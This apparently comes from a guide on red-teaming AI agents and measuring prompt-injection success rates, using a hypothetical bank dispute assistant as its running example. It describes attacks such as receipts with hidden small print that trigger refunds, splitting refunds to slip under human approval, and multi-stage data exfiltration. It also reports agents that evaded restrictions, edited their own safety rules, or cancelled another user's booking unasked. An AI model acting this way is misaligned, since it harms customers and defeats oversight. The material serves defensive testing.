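CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published an experiment in January 2025 that shows how much test results depend on who wrote the attacks. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

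Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker could practise on another company's agent before trying the bank's.

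The model was the same in both tests. The 11% measured its resistance to known attacks, and a bank that buys a test made up of published attacks gets the same kind of measurement. Such tests can also overstate the strength of defences added around a model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

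CAISI also examined five attack goals separately, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the goals differed greatly in seriousness. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program worked often and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Large-scale data theft worked less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because the harm would be much greater. For the dispute assistant, a tester should likewise report undeserved refunds separately from leaks of other customers' receipts.

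When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, practically all the attacks would have worked at least once. The remaining 20% must therefore include some that hardly ever worked, so repetition helps an attacker much more with some goals than with others.

Before running the experiment, CAISI's staff spent several days fixing faults in AgentDojo's scenarios and writing new scenarios. They published the extended version as *AgentDojo Inspect*, which includes a simulated terminal for testing whether an agent will run an attacker's program. Any bank that adopts a public test should expect to make some repairs, since a faulty check can make a safe agent look unsafe or hide a successful attack.

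### What newer results show

Models have become much harder to hijack since then, but results still vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan for Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for its successor, Opus 4.6, from February 2026. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test of Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

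| Model | Setting | Success at first attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating software through its screens | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

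The rows may be based on different sets of attacks, so it is safer to compare results within a single test. In the test where Opus 5's figure was 2.0%, the figure was 5.5% for the slightly older Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and almost none in another, so a bank cannot choose a language model for its dispute assistant from its score on a coding test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on two attack surfaces to see whether the models that are safer on one are also safer on the other.

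Safeguards in the software around the model can also reduce successful attacks. When Opus 5 operated a web browser without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. With safeguards that examined what the model read and reviewed risky actions before they ran, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* makes clear that these safeguards were in Anthropic's own software, so a bank that builds its own assistant on the model may not get them. Safeguards also don't always help this much. With them, the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts on screens was still 57.1%.

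Indirect attacks remain harder to stop than direct ones. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. That is roughly one failure in 10,000 for text a user types and one in 35 for text in something the model reads, such as a receipt.

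High scores on common tests are also less informative than they once were. OpenAI now trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its models, and its *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the latest of these models have saturated the commonly used tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal much. Models still fail harder tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that uses code to check outcomes, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security company and has an interest in finding weaknesses.

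At a success rate of 0.2%, a fraudster attacking the dispute assistant would lose money, spending $15,000 on 500 claims at $30 each to collect about one $200 refund. But an average of 0.2% over 1,130 attacks could mean either that all of them work very rarely or that two of them work every time. In the second case, a fraudster would use only those two.

### Four levels of evidence

After an attack succeeds or appears to fail, the testers need to know why. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of evidence for agents in finance. They call the first three black-box, grey-box and white-box, but use these terms to describe how much the evaluator examines, not what the attacker knows.

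Suppose the dishonest shop's $180 claim produces a polite refusal and, at the same time, a credit in the ledger.

| Level | What the evaluator examines | What it shows about the $180 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The customer's message and the assistant's reply | A correct refusal |
| Partial logs | The reply, the retrieved passages and a summary of tool calls | One call to the refund tool, which the reply does not mention |
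| Full trace | Every step in order, with the exact contents of each tool call | The merchant and date sent to the fraud model do not match the payment record, and the payment came before the refusal |
| Replay | The same case, run again with one part changed at a time | Which part has to change to prevent the payment |

A validator given only the final output would pass the assistant on this case. Partial logs show that something went wrong. The full trace shows the order of events and points to the receipt as the likely source of the false details, but it cannot prove that the small print caused them, because language models also make such mistakes on their own.

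Replay can settle that. Because the model's output varies, the tester runs each version several times. Say the original claim leads to a payment in 12 of 20 runs:

- With the small print removed, the assistant pays in none of the 20 runs, so the small print is the cause.
- With a different language model, it pays in 3. A new model would reduce the problem without removing it.
- With a receipt reader that passes on only merchant, date and amount, it pays in none.
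- With the original reader and a refund tool that checks the policy for itself, the language model still asks for the money in 12 runs, and the tool refuses every time.

Each of the last three results points to a possible repair, which a different team would make in each case. Payzun and colleagues suggest other substitutions, such as turning retrieval off or giving the model prepared tool results. Testers should replay a successful attack promptly, because the supplier may withdraw a rented model.

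Payzun and colleagues, of the consulting firm Prometeia, argue from their experience validating such systems for financial institutions. They do not report an experiment comparing the four levels. But the agents that acted first and refused afterwards are good evidence for their main point, that a correct-looking answer can hide unsafe steps. They recommend checking more than the final output, and checking more closely as an agent gains authority to change real systems. For an assistant that can pay out money, that means keeping a full trace of every test. The tests should preferably use invented customers, because a trace records everything the customer sent.

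### Weaknesses that combine

The most damaging attacks often combine several faults, none of which looks alarming alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a three-stage attack from a Microsoft operation. The testers first learned which internal functions a system had by prompting it in a language that is rare in training data. They then planted content that led the model to write a program using those functions. When the program ran, it sent private user data out of the system. A list of function names seems harmless, and many products let a model write code, but together they caused damage because this system also ran the code and let the data leave.

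In a July 2026 article on Mondaq, the law firm ZwillGen described a similar case involving a consumer assistant for everyday tasks. The firm's testers used the chat window available to every customer to gain full, lasting control of the agent's computer environment. The agent would run commands there, and when a restriction blocked one route, it looked for another without being asked. Its safety rules were in an ordinary text file that it could change. The testers removed the rules and had the agent write a plan for further attacks, which they did not carry out.

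ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes a useful method for testing agents. Testers give the agent a goal without prescribing how to reach it, put an obstacle in the way, and see whether the agent stops, asks for permission or finds a way around it. An earlier version of the article described a case involving an unnamed product, but the version revised on August 28 replaces it with patterns from several assessments, so outsiders cannot check the details.

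That method can reveal problems even without an attacker. ZwillGen retells a news story from Australia in which a gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. Without being told to, the assistant tried a cancellation function on another member's place in the waiting list, which moved its own user up one position.

A tester could try something similar on the dispute assistant by filing an honest claim for $380. The language model cannot refund more than $200 without human approval, but it might request two refunds of $190, and the reviewer would never see the claim. ZwillGen warns that agents can get past human approval by dividing a large action into steps that look routine. The bank can prevent this by having the refund tool apply the limit to the total refunded on a purchase.

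### Measuring lost usefulness

Security results need a second set of figures showing how well the system still does its job. An assistant that refused every claim would never pay an undeserved refund, but it would be useless and would give the dishonest hotel the refusals it wanted.

Debenedetti and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness both with and without an attack. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share that it completes correctly with hostile text present, and without doing anything the attacker wanted. In 2024, most models completed between 10 and 25 percentage points fewer tasks under attack. The second measure also detects attacks that stop the agent from working without making it do anything else. For example, small print might confuse the dispute assistant so badly that an honest guest gets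 no answer, which harms the guest even though no money is stolen.

The legitimate tasks need to include documents with harmless instructions. A genuine hotel receipt may tell guests to quote the booking number in any refund claim, and the assistant should ask for that number if it is missing. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark used in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties. A filter that blocks every instruction in a document would do well against attacks but badly on these tasks.

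Models that resist misuse better sometimes also refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

Suppose the bank compares three versions of its dispute assistant, using genuine claims that deserve a refund and false ones that do not.

| Version | Genuine claims handled correctly, no attack | Genuine claims handled correctly, hostile text present | False claims paid |
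|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92% | 70% | 12% |
| Filter on receipts | 88% | 84% | 2% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filter lowers the share of false claims paid from 12% to 2% and helps honest customers whose receipts contain hostile text. When there is no attack, it spoils four in every 100 genuine claims. If all 9,700 honest disputes in a month deserve a refund, that affects 388 customers a month.

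The filter's cost depends on what the software does with the receipts it stops. If it sends those 388 claims to a clerk, at $10 each, the bank pays $3,880 a month, which is cheap protection against a scheme that could take $100,000. If it rejects them, and the average claim is $150, the bank fails to pay honest customers $58,200 that it owes them.

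## Counting successes when the system behaves differently each time

Testers of the dispute assistant might report that 2% of their attacks succeeded. This figure is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions. It means very little if the testers don't report the conditions, because they can raise or lower it a great deal without changing the assistant.

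### What a success rate has to state

Suppose the testers upload 300 forged receipts and six of them lead to refunds. To make use of the 2%, a reader needs to know:

- the goal, in this case a refund credited for a purchase that never took place, and not merely a reply that promises one
- the attack set, including who wrote the hidden texts and whether there were 300 of them or 30 that the testers uploaded ten times each
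- the number of attempts allowed before the testers counted a text as a failure
- the versions of the models, prompts, tools and permissions
- the judge, meaning the rule, person or model that decided whether an attempt succeeded.

Readers also need to know the denominator of a success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published "attack success rates" usually give the share of goals reached, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked. If testers try ten texts for each of 20 goals, and succeed once on each of ten goals and never on the rest, they can correctly report success on 5% of attempts or 50% of goals.

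### Repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so

> chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
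| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A fraudster with 20 stolen accounts can file 100 disputes a month, so an attack that works 1% of the time will probably work at least once in the first month. At $30 a claim, it would still lose money. The formula matters most when the attacker needs only one success, for example to get one particular customer's bank details.

A different calculation applies when one failure would expose the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*^*k*, which *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses to measure how reliable a jailbreak is. An attack that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of working ten times in a row. Those odds might deter a dishonest employee, but not a fraudster using other people's accounts.

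### When attempts are not independent

Suppose two versions of the assistant are each tested with the same 100 attack texts. Against version A, every text works 1% of the time. Against version B, one text always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1% for both, but an attacker's prospects are very different.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success, version A | Chance of success, version B |
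|---|---|---|
| Picks one text at random and sends it 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Sends each of the 100 texts once | 63% | 100% |

Testers can tell the two versions apart only if they repeat individual texts and record the results separately.

Real results usually fall between these extremes. In CAISI's hijacking experiment, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost exactly 100%. The results fit much better with a simple model in which 80% of the attacks work about 71% of the time and the rest never work. The true pattern is surely more complicated, but the attacks clearly differed from one another far more than repeated runs of the same attack did.

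Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this variation into a forecast. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After a small number of attempts, *n*, at each goal, they estimate the result of a larger number, *N*:

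> share of goals unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the curve to the results, and it is small when many of the goals are nearly impossible to reach. Suppose 40% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is then about 16% unbroken. If all the goals were equally easy, it would be about 0.01%.

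In experiments, forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on data from 100, were wrong by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. Each forecast applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of goals that produced the data. The ranking of two attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the text did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

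Attempts can also stop being independent over time. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, and an attacker has no chance once the bank has frozen their accounts. Testers should therefore record the attempts in order and note when anything changed.

### What a run of failures proves

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. The 95% upper limit is the success rate at which 300 straight failures would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives a limit of about 1%. A simple approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

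The number of attempts needed depends on what the bank wants to rule out. If each claim costs the attacker $30 and each refund brings in $200, an attack on the dispute assistant pays only if it works more than 15% of the time, and 19 straight failures put the upper limit on its success rate below that. Showing that an attack leaks private data less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 straight failures.

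These limits apply only to attacks of the kind the testers tried. If the 300 attempts were 30 texts tried ten times each, they provide much less evidence about new texts. Even if 10% of similar texts worked every time, the testers would have had about a 5% chance of picking 30 that didn't. Failures with published attacks, however many, also put no limit on how often new attacks will succeed. CAISI's testers raised the success rate from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks.

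The true success rate is also uncertain when some attacks succeed. If a forged receipt leads to a payment in 12 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 36% to 81%. If it never succeeds in another 20 runs after a repair, the upper limit is still about 14%.

The less often an attack originally worked, the more times testers have to retry it after a fix. If it worked 10% of the time, they need 29 straight failures to meet the usual 5% standard, because that many would happen by chance 4.7% of the time even if the fix had done nothing. They need five if the attack worked half the time and 299 if it worked 1% of the time.

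The 10% is an estimate. If it came from two successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could have been as low as 1.2%, and testers would need about 240 failures to rule out luck. They can avoid much of this uncertainty by repeating a successful attack many times before anyone repairs the fault.

### The judge's mistakes

Code that looks for a credit in the refund ledger will rarely be wrong about whether the bank paid. Other goals are harder to check. For example, a person or a language model has to read a reply to decide whether it gave away another customer's details, and either judge can make mistakes. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures it marks as failures.

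Suppose an attack really works 1% of the time, and the judge has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. In 10,000 attempts, the results would be:

| | Marked as success | Marked as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real failures | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The measured success rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and two thirds of the reported successes are false. The judge is accurate by most standards, but there are 99 times as many failures as successes, so even a small error rate on the failures swamps the real successes. In general,

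> measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and rearranging gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

> true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the table, the corrected rate is (0.0293 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, along with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. The paper estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from examples that people have also labelled.

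The correction works poorly when successes are rare. If a tester assumes the judge's specificity is 98% but it is actually 97%, the tester would correct the measured rate of 3.9% to 2.1%, double the true rate. If the specificity is actually 99%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. Estimating a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labelled failures.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that corrected estimates degrade sharply as judges get less accurate. This is because the correction magnifies errors in the measured rate. If a judge gets only 60% of successes and 60% of failures right, the tester divides by 0.2, which multiplies those errors by five.

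It would take less work for a person to read the 293 flagged replies and throw out the 198 false successes. This would not find the five real successes that the judge missed. A random sample of 500 unflagged replies would probably contain none of them, so testers should give the judge some known successes and see how many it flags. This is especially important when the judge reports no successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines language-model judges of agents that handle transactions, warns that a rate of 0% from such a judge sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some cases independently.

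### How far judges disagree

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three small language models, using 50 harmful requests, and compared several judges of the results. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases put its success rate at 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A language model that also considered whether the replies were specific and convincing put it at 2.7%, the lowest.

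Much of the gap comes from replies that neither refuse the request nor help a criminal. Of 50 replies that the researchers read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The 2.7% may be wrong, because nobody had checked the stricter judge against independent human labels in this setting.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was difficult because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had marked as harmful, but these are the replies that determine a success rate. Agreement among the judges was not a reliable sign that they were right.

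False successes also build up when an attacker gets many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each failure would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if every attempt had failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar problem with the Best-of-N attack, which generates many replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

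Developers of testing tools sometimes publish a single accuracy figure for their judge. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) reports 92% for the judge used in its set of 25 jailbreak tests. That may be good enough when attacks often succeed. But if the true success rate were 1%, and a judge were wrong about 8% of successes and 8% of failures, about nine in ten of the successes it reported would be false.

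### The 2026 competition

The largest public test of indirect prompt injection so far shows that one set of results can produce many different success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the test, a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They succeeded against every model at least once, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

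Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a user's urgent emails. The participant wrote the hostile text in one email, file or web page that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if ordinary code confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply hid this from the user. If the agent marked an important email as read and then mentioned the suspicious instruction, the attack would not count, although the user might still miss a deadline.

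Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Those successes made up 3.2% of all attempts, including the ones participants didn't submit.

Participants succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, but they broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 80% of them. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder than others, or received far fewer attempts.

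The attempts were also not independent. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and participants reused attacks that worked. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate against agents that use tools. An interval that narrow would be reasonable if the attempts were independent, but a different group of participants could easily have produced a rate outside it.

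Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, notes that successful attacks kept coming at a roughly constant rate. Participants would probably have broken more scenarios in a longer contest.

The rates are hard to interpret for a deployed system. The participants had advantages that most criminals lack. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked suppliers to turn off extra filters. But each attack had only one turn to work, and the averages include rough drafts and attempts by beginners. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

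The comparison between models is more useful because the rules were the same for all of them, most attracted a similar number of attackers, and the attackers did not know which model they were attacking. It is still imperfect, since three models that cannot read images were left out of eight of the 37 scenarios, and GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds. After the contest, the researchers reran up to 2,679 successful attacks on each model. The 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests for learning what determined people can do to models that already resist the known attacks.

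### Comparing one rate with another

Opus 4.5's 0.5% and the 2.8% that The Decoder reports for Claude Fable 5, a newer model from the same company, do not show which model is easier to attack. The 0.5% is the share of all attempts that succeeded in an open contest, while the 2.8% is the success rate after 15 attempts in a separate Gray Swan test.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The rates must describe quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. They compare breaking the first condition to judging a new medicine by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

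One study reported that its method of varying a model's settings succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an established attack, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the established attack had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition without any attack. They sent 160 plain requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies vary widely. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but most of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

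Testers of the dispute assistant need the same kind of baseline. If the assistant pays 3% of false claims without hidden text and 4% of those with it, the hidden text accounts for at most a small part of the problem.

An unsuitable set of goals can also spoil a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published collection of "harmful" requests included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that, of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. A bank would make the same mistake if it counted it as a success whenever the assistant revealed the $200 limit, when that limit was already printed on the bank's website.

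Even identical goals and attempts are not enough if the judge finds one system's replies harder to assess. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each:

| | Real successes marked as successes | Real failures marked as successes | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

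System B looks much less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge. Overall accuracy is 80% in both cases, so a validator who sees only that figure could not notice the problem. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack.

A bank choosing between two language models can meet most of these conditions by running the same attacks on both the same number of times and having a person check the flagged results. It should also give the testers equal time to write new attacks for each model. Otherwise, the model that the published attacks were written for is at a disadvantage.

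### When one success is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply these conditions to every test. Red teaming can also serve as an existence proof, showing that something bad can happen but not how often. This is often more valuable to a security tester than a measured rate.

Suppose a tester tries 400 different texts and one of them makes the dispute assistant include another customer's address in its reply. The tester should send that text again, perhaps 20 times, rather than report a success rate of 0.25%, which would obscure the finding. If the text works 16 times out of 20, the rate that matters is 80%, because an attacker who finds it will use it and ignore the other 399.

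The finding has to be reproducible, so another person must be able to follow the written steps on the same versions and get the result again, though the attack need not work every time. In the competition, many successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model, so an attack that succeeds once may rarely succeed again. Even a rare success may matter if the harm is severe, since nobody can take back a customer's address once a stranger has read it.

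With ordinary software, one successful attack can be enough to prove a flaw. If the refund tool pays a $250 request sent directly to it, the limit is missing from the code, and testers would learn nothing more by sending the request another 299 times. The bank needs a success rate when it wants to know whether a new version is safer than the old one, or how much a fraudster could collect with a limited number of claims.

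## Running the test: people, tools and containment

Suppose two testers have ten working days, a copy of the dispute assistant and written permission to attack it. They will get the most from their time if they explore the system first, then send many quick attacks, and then work by hand on whatever looked promising.

### The order of work

The testers spend the first day on reconnaissance. They file a few honest disputes, read the logs and compare what the assistant does with the diagram in the threat model. They may find that it keeps notes on each customer, which the diagram doesn't show.

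For the next two days the testers send broad, low-effort probes, mostly published tricks, through every route that their imitated attackers could use. Suppose 600 probes produce no refund, but after nine of them the language model repeats a receipt's small print as if it were bank policy. The testers use those nine results to decide what to investigate further.

A tester spends the next four days on focused manual testing. They pick one of the nine receipts, change its wording or layout, and check the logs after each upload. Eventually the language model outputs a request for a $180 refund, but the fraud score is 0.41 and the software blocks the payment.

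The testers then look for a second weakness to combine with the first. If they found a type of merchant that scores unusually low in their earlier work on the fraud model, they can put such a merchant on the receipt. Together, the two weaknesses produce a credit in the ledger, which neither could do alone. The testers spend the last two days reproducing the attack and cleaning up.

*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies that uses a longer list of stages for network attacks. It has seven, from reconnaissance to persistence, which means keeping access to the system after the break-in. Persistence is easy to overlook when each dispute seems to start afresh. One of the reviewed studies found that hostile web content could plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they affected later sessions and other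 sites. After a successful attack on the dispute assistant, a tester should therefore file an ordinary claim from the same account and check whether the old receipt still influences the assistant.

### What to record

A colleague who was not there should be able to repeat a finding from the record alone. Besides the versions and settings that the team listed when it set the scope, each attempt needs:

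- the exact message or file, in the form the testers sent it
- the account, the time and the starting state, including earlier disputes and stored notes
- every tool call, with its contents and result
- the evidence of the outcome, such as a ledger entry, and who or what judged it
- the number of runs and the number of successes
- anything the attempt changed, and how the testers put it back

Testers tend to neglect the starting state. If the fraud score counts a customer's recent disputes, an attack may fail only because a colleague reused an account with 30 test claims on it.

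Passwords and keys found during a test need their own record. The review Markovic describes recommends noting where each one came from, who owns it, which targets the testers may try it on, when it expires and how they may check it. A key found in the dispute assistant's logs might give access to the supplier's computers, which the bank has no right to attack. The review also recommends that testers restore every file, permission and scheduled task that an agent has modified, and measure how completely they did so.

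### How automated tools are built

Most tools for attacking language models have four parts.

| Part | What it does | For the dispute assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | Produces hostile text, from a stored list or with a language model | Writes small print that presents a refund as approved |
| Transformer | Changes the form of the text | Translates it, encodes it or prints it on a picture of a receipt |
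| Target connector | Delivers the attack and collects the result | Logs in as a customer, uploads the receipt and reads the reply |
| Judge | Decides whether the attempt succeeded | Looks for a credit in the refund ledger |

This "transformer" is unrelated to the type of neural network of the same name. The simplest tools stop after the judge's verdict, while more elaborate ones return the verdict to the generator, which revises the attack and tries again.

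Three free tools are widely used. NVIDIA's garak works like a vulnerability scanner, with dozens of categories of ready-made probes and detectors that examine the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT is a programming toolkit for attacks that unfold over several messages. Testers write code to combine its transformers ("converters") and judges ("scorers"). Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, takes its tests from a configuration file, which makes it convenient to run the same tests on every new version of a system. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists new releases of all three since September. It advises buyers to check, among other things, whether a tool can attack the real application as well as a bare model, and whether it can plant attacks in documents.

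The target connector is the part most likely to need custom work, and its faults can make the system look more secure than it is. Suppose a tool reports 20 refunds from 1,000 attempts, or 2%. If 600 of those hit the limit on disputes per account and never reached the language model, the success rate among the attempts that reached it was 5%. Testers should make the tool count errors separately from failed attacks.

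### An agent that runs the attacks

With the newest tools, the tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them and sorts the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at the security company Dreadnode. The target was Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model from Meta, and the 68 goals included getting it to write ransomware. Without any human-written code, the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours and reported an 85% success rate.

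The speed is more impressive than the 85% figure, which matches 573 findings from 674 attacks. Only 401 attacks (59.5%) ended in a full jailbreak and another 20 in partial compliance, so at least 152 findings must come from attacks that the study classified as refusals. Attacks also averaged about 11 trials each. The same language model wrote and judged the attacks, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can exaggerate severity.

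Llama Scout was also an easy target, since attacks worked 80% of the time even when the agent applied no transformer. The researchers attacked the model by itself, with no refund tool or customer records behind it, and did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with that of human experts. They expect a full assessment to take days.

Reading the agent's 573 findings at ten minutes each would take a person about 95 hours, compared with the three hours the agent took to produce them. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* argues that the scarce skill is now triage, or deciding which findings matter in a particular system and which are the judge's mistakes.

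An attacking agent's success also depends on how many times it can revise its work. Chen and colleagues built an agent to attack other agents. In simulated customer-management software, its success rate rose from about 37% in the first round to over 85% within three rounds and nearly 100% after ten.

The harness, which is the software that supplies the attacking model's instructions, tools and memory, also affects the results. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security vendor Lasso found the harness can influence the results as much as the model does. A bank that changes its testing tool between two annual tests could therefore see fewer successful attacks without being any safer. Testers should record the attacking model and harness as carefully as the versions of the target. When they adopt a new tool, they should keep using the old one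 for at least one more round.

### What people still find

Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends on context, combining weaknesses in new ways, and testing kinds of system with little history of attacks. This is an informed opinion from someone who builds the tools, and nobody has tested it formally.

The evidence on how well agents combine weaknesses is mixed and changing quickly. The review of 111 studies found that agents handle single stages well but lose track when moving between them, for instance by trying a password on the wrong machine. On one benchmark it cites, complete attacks succeeded 31% of the time. But a research system named Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best alternative did so in 3.

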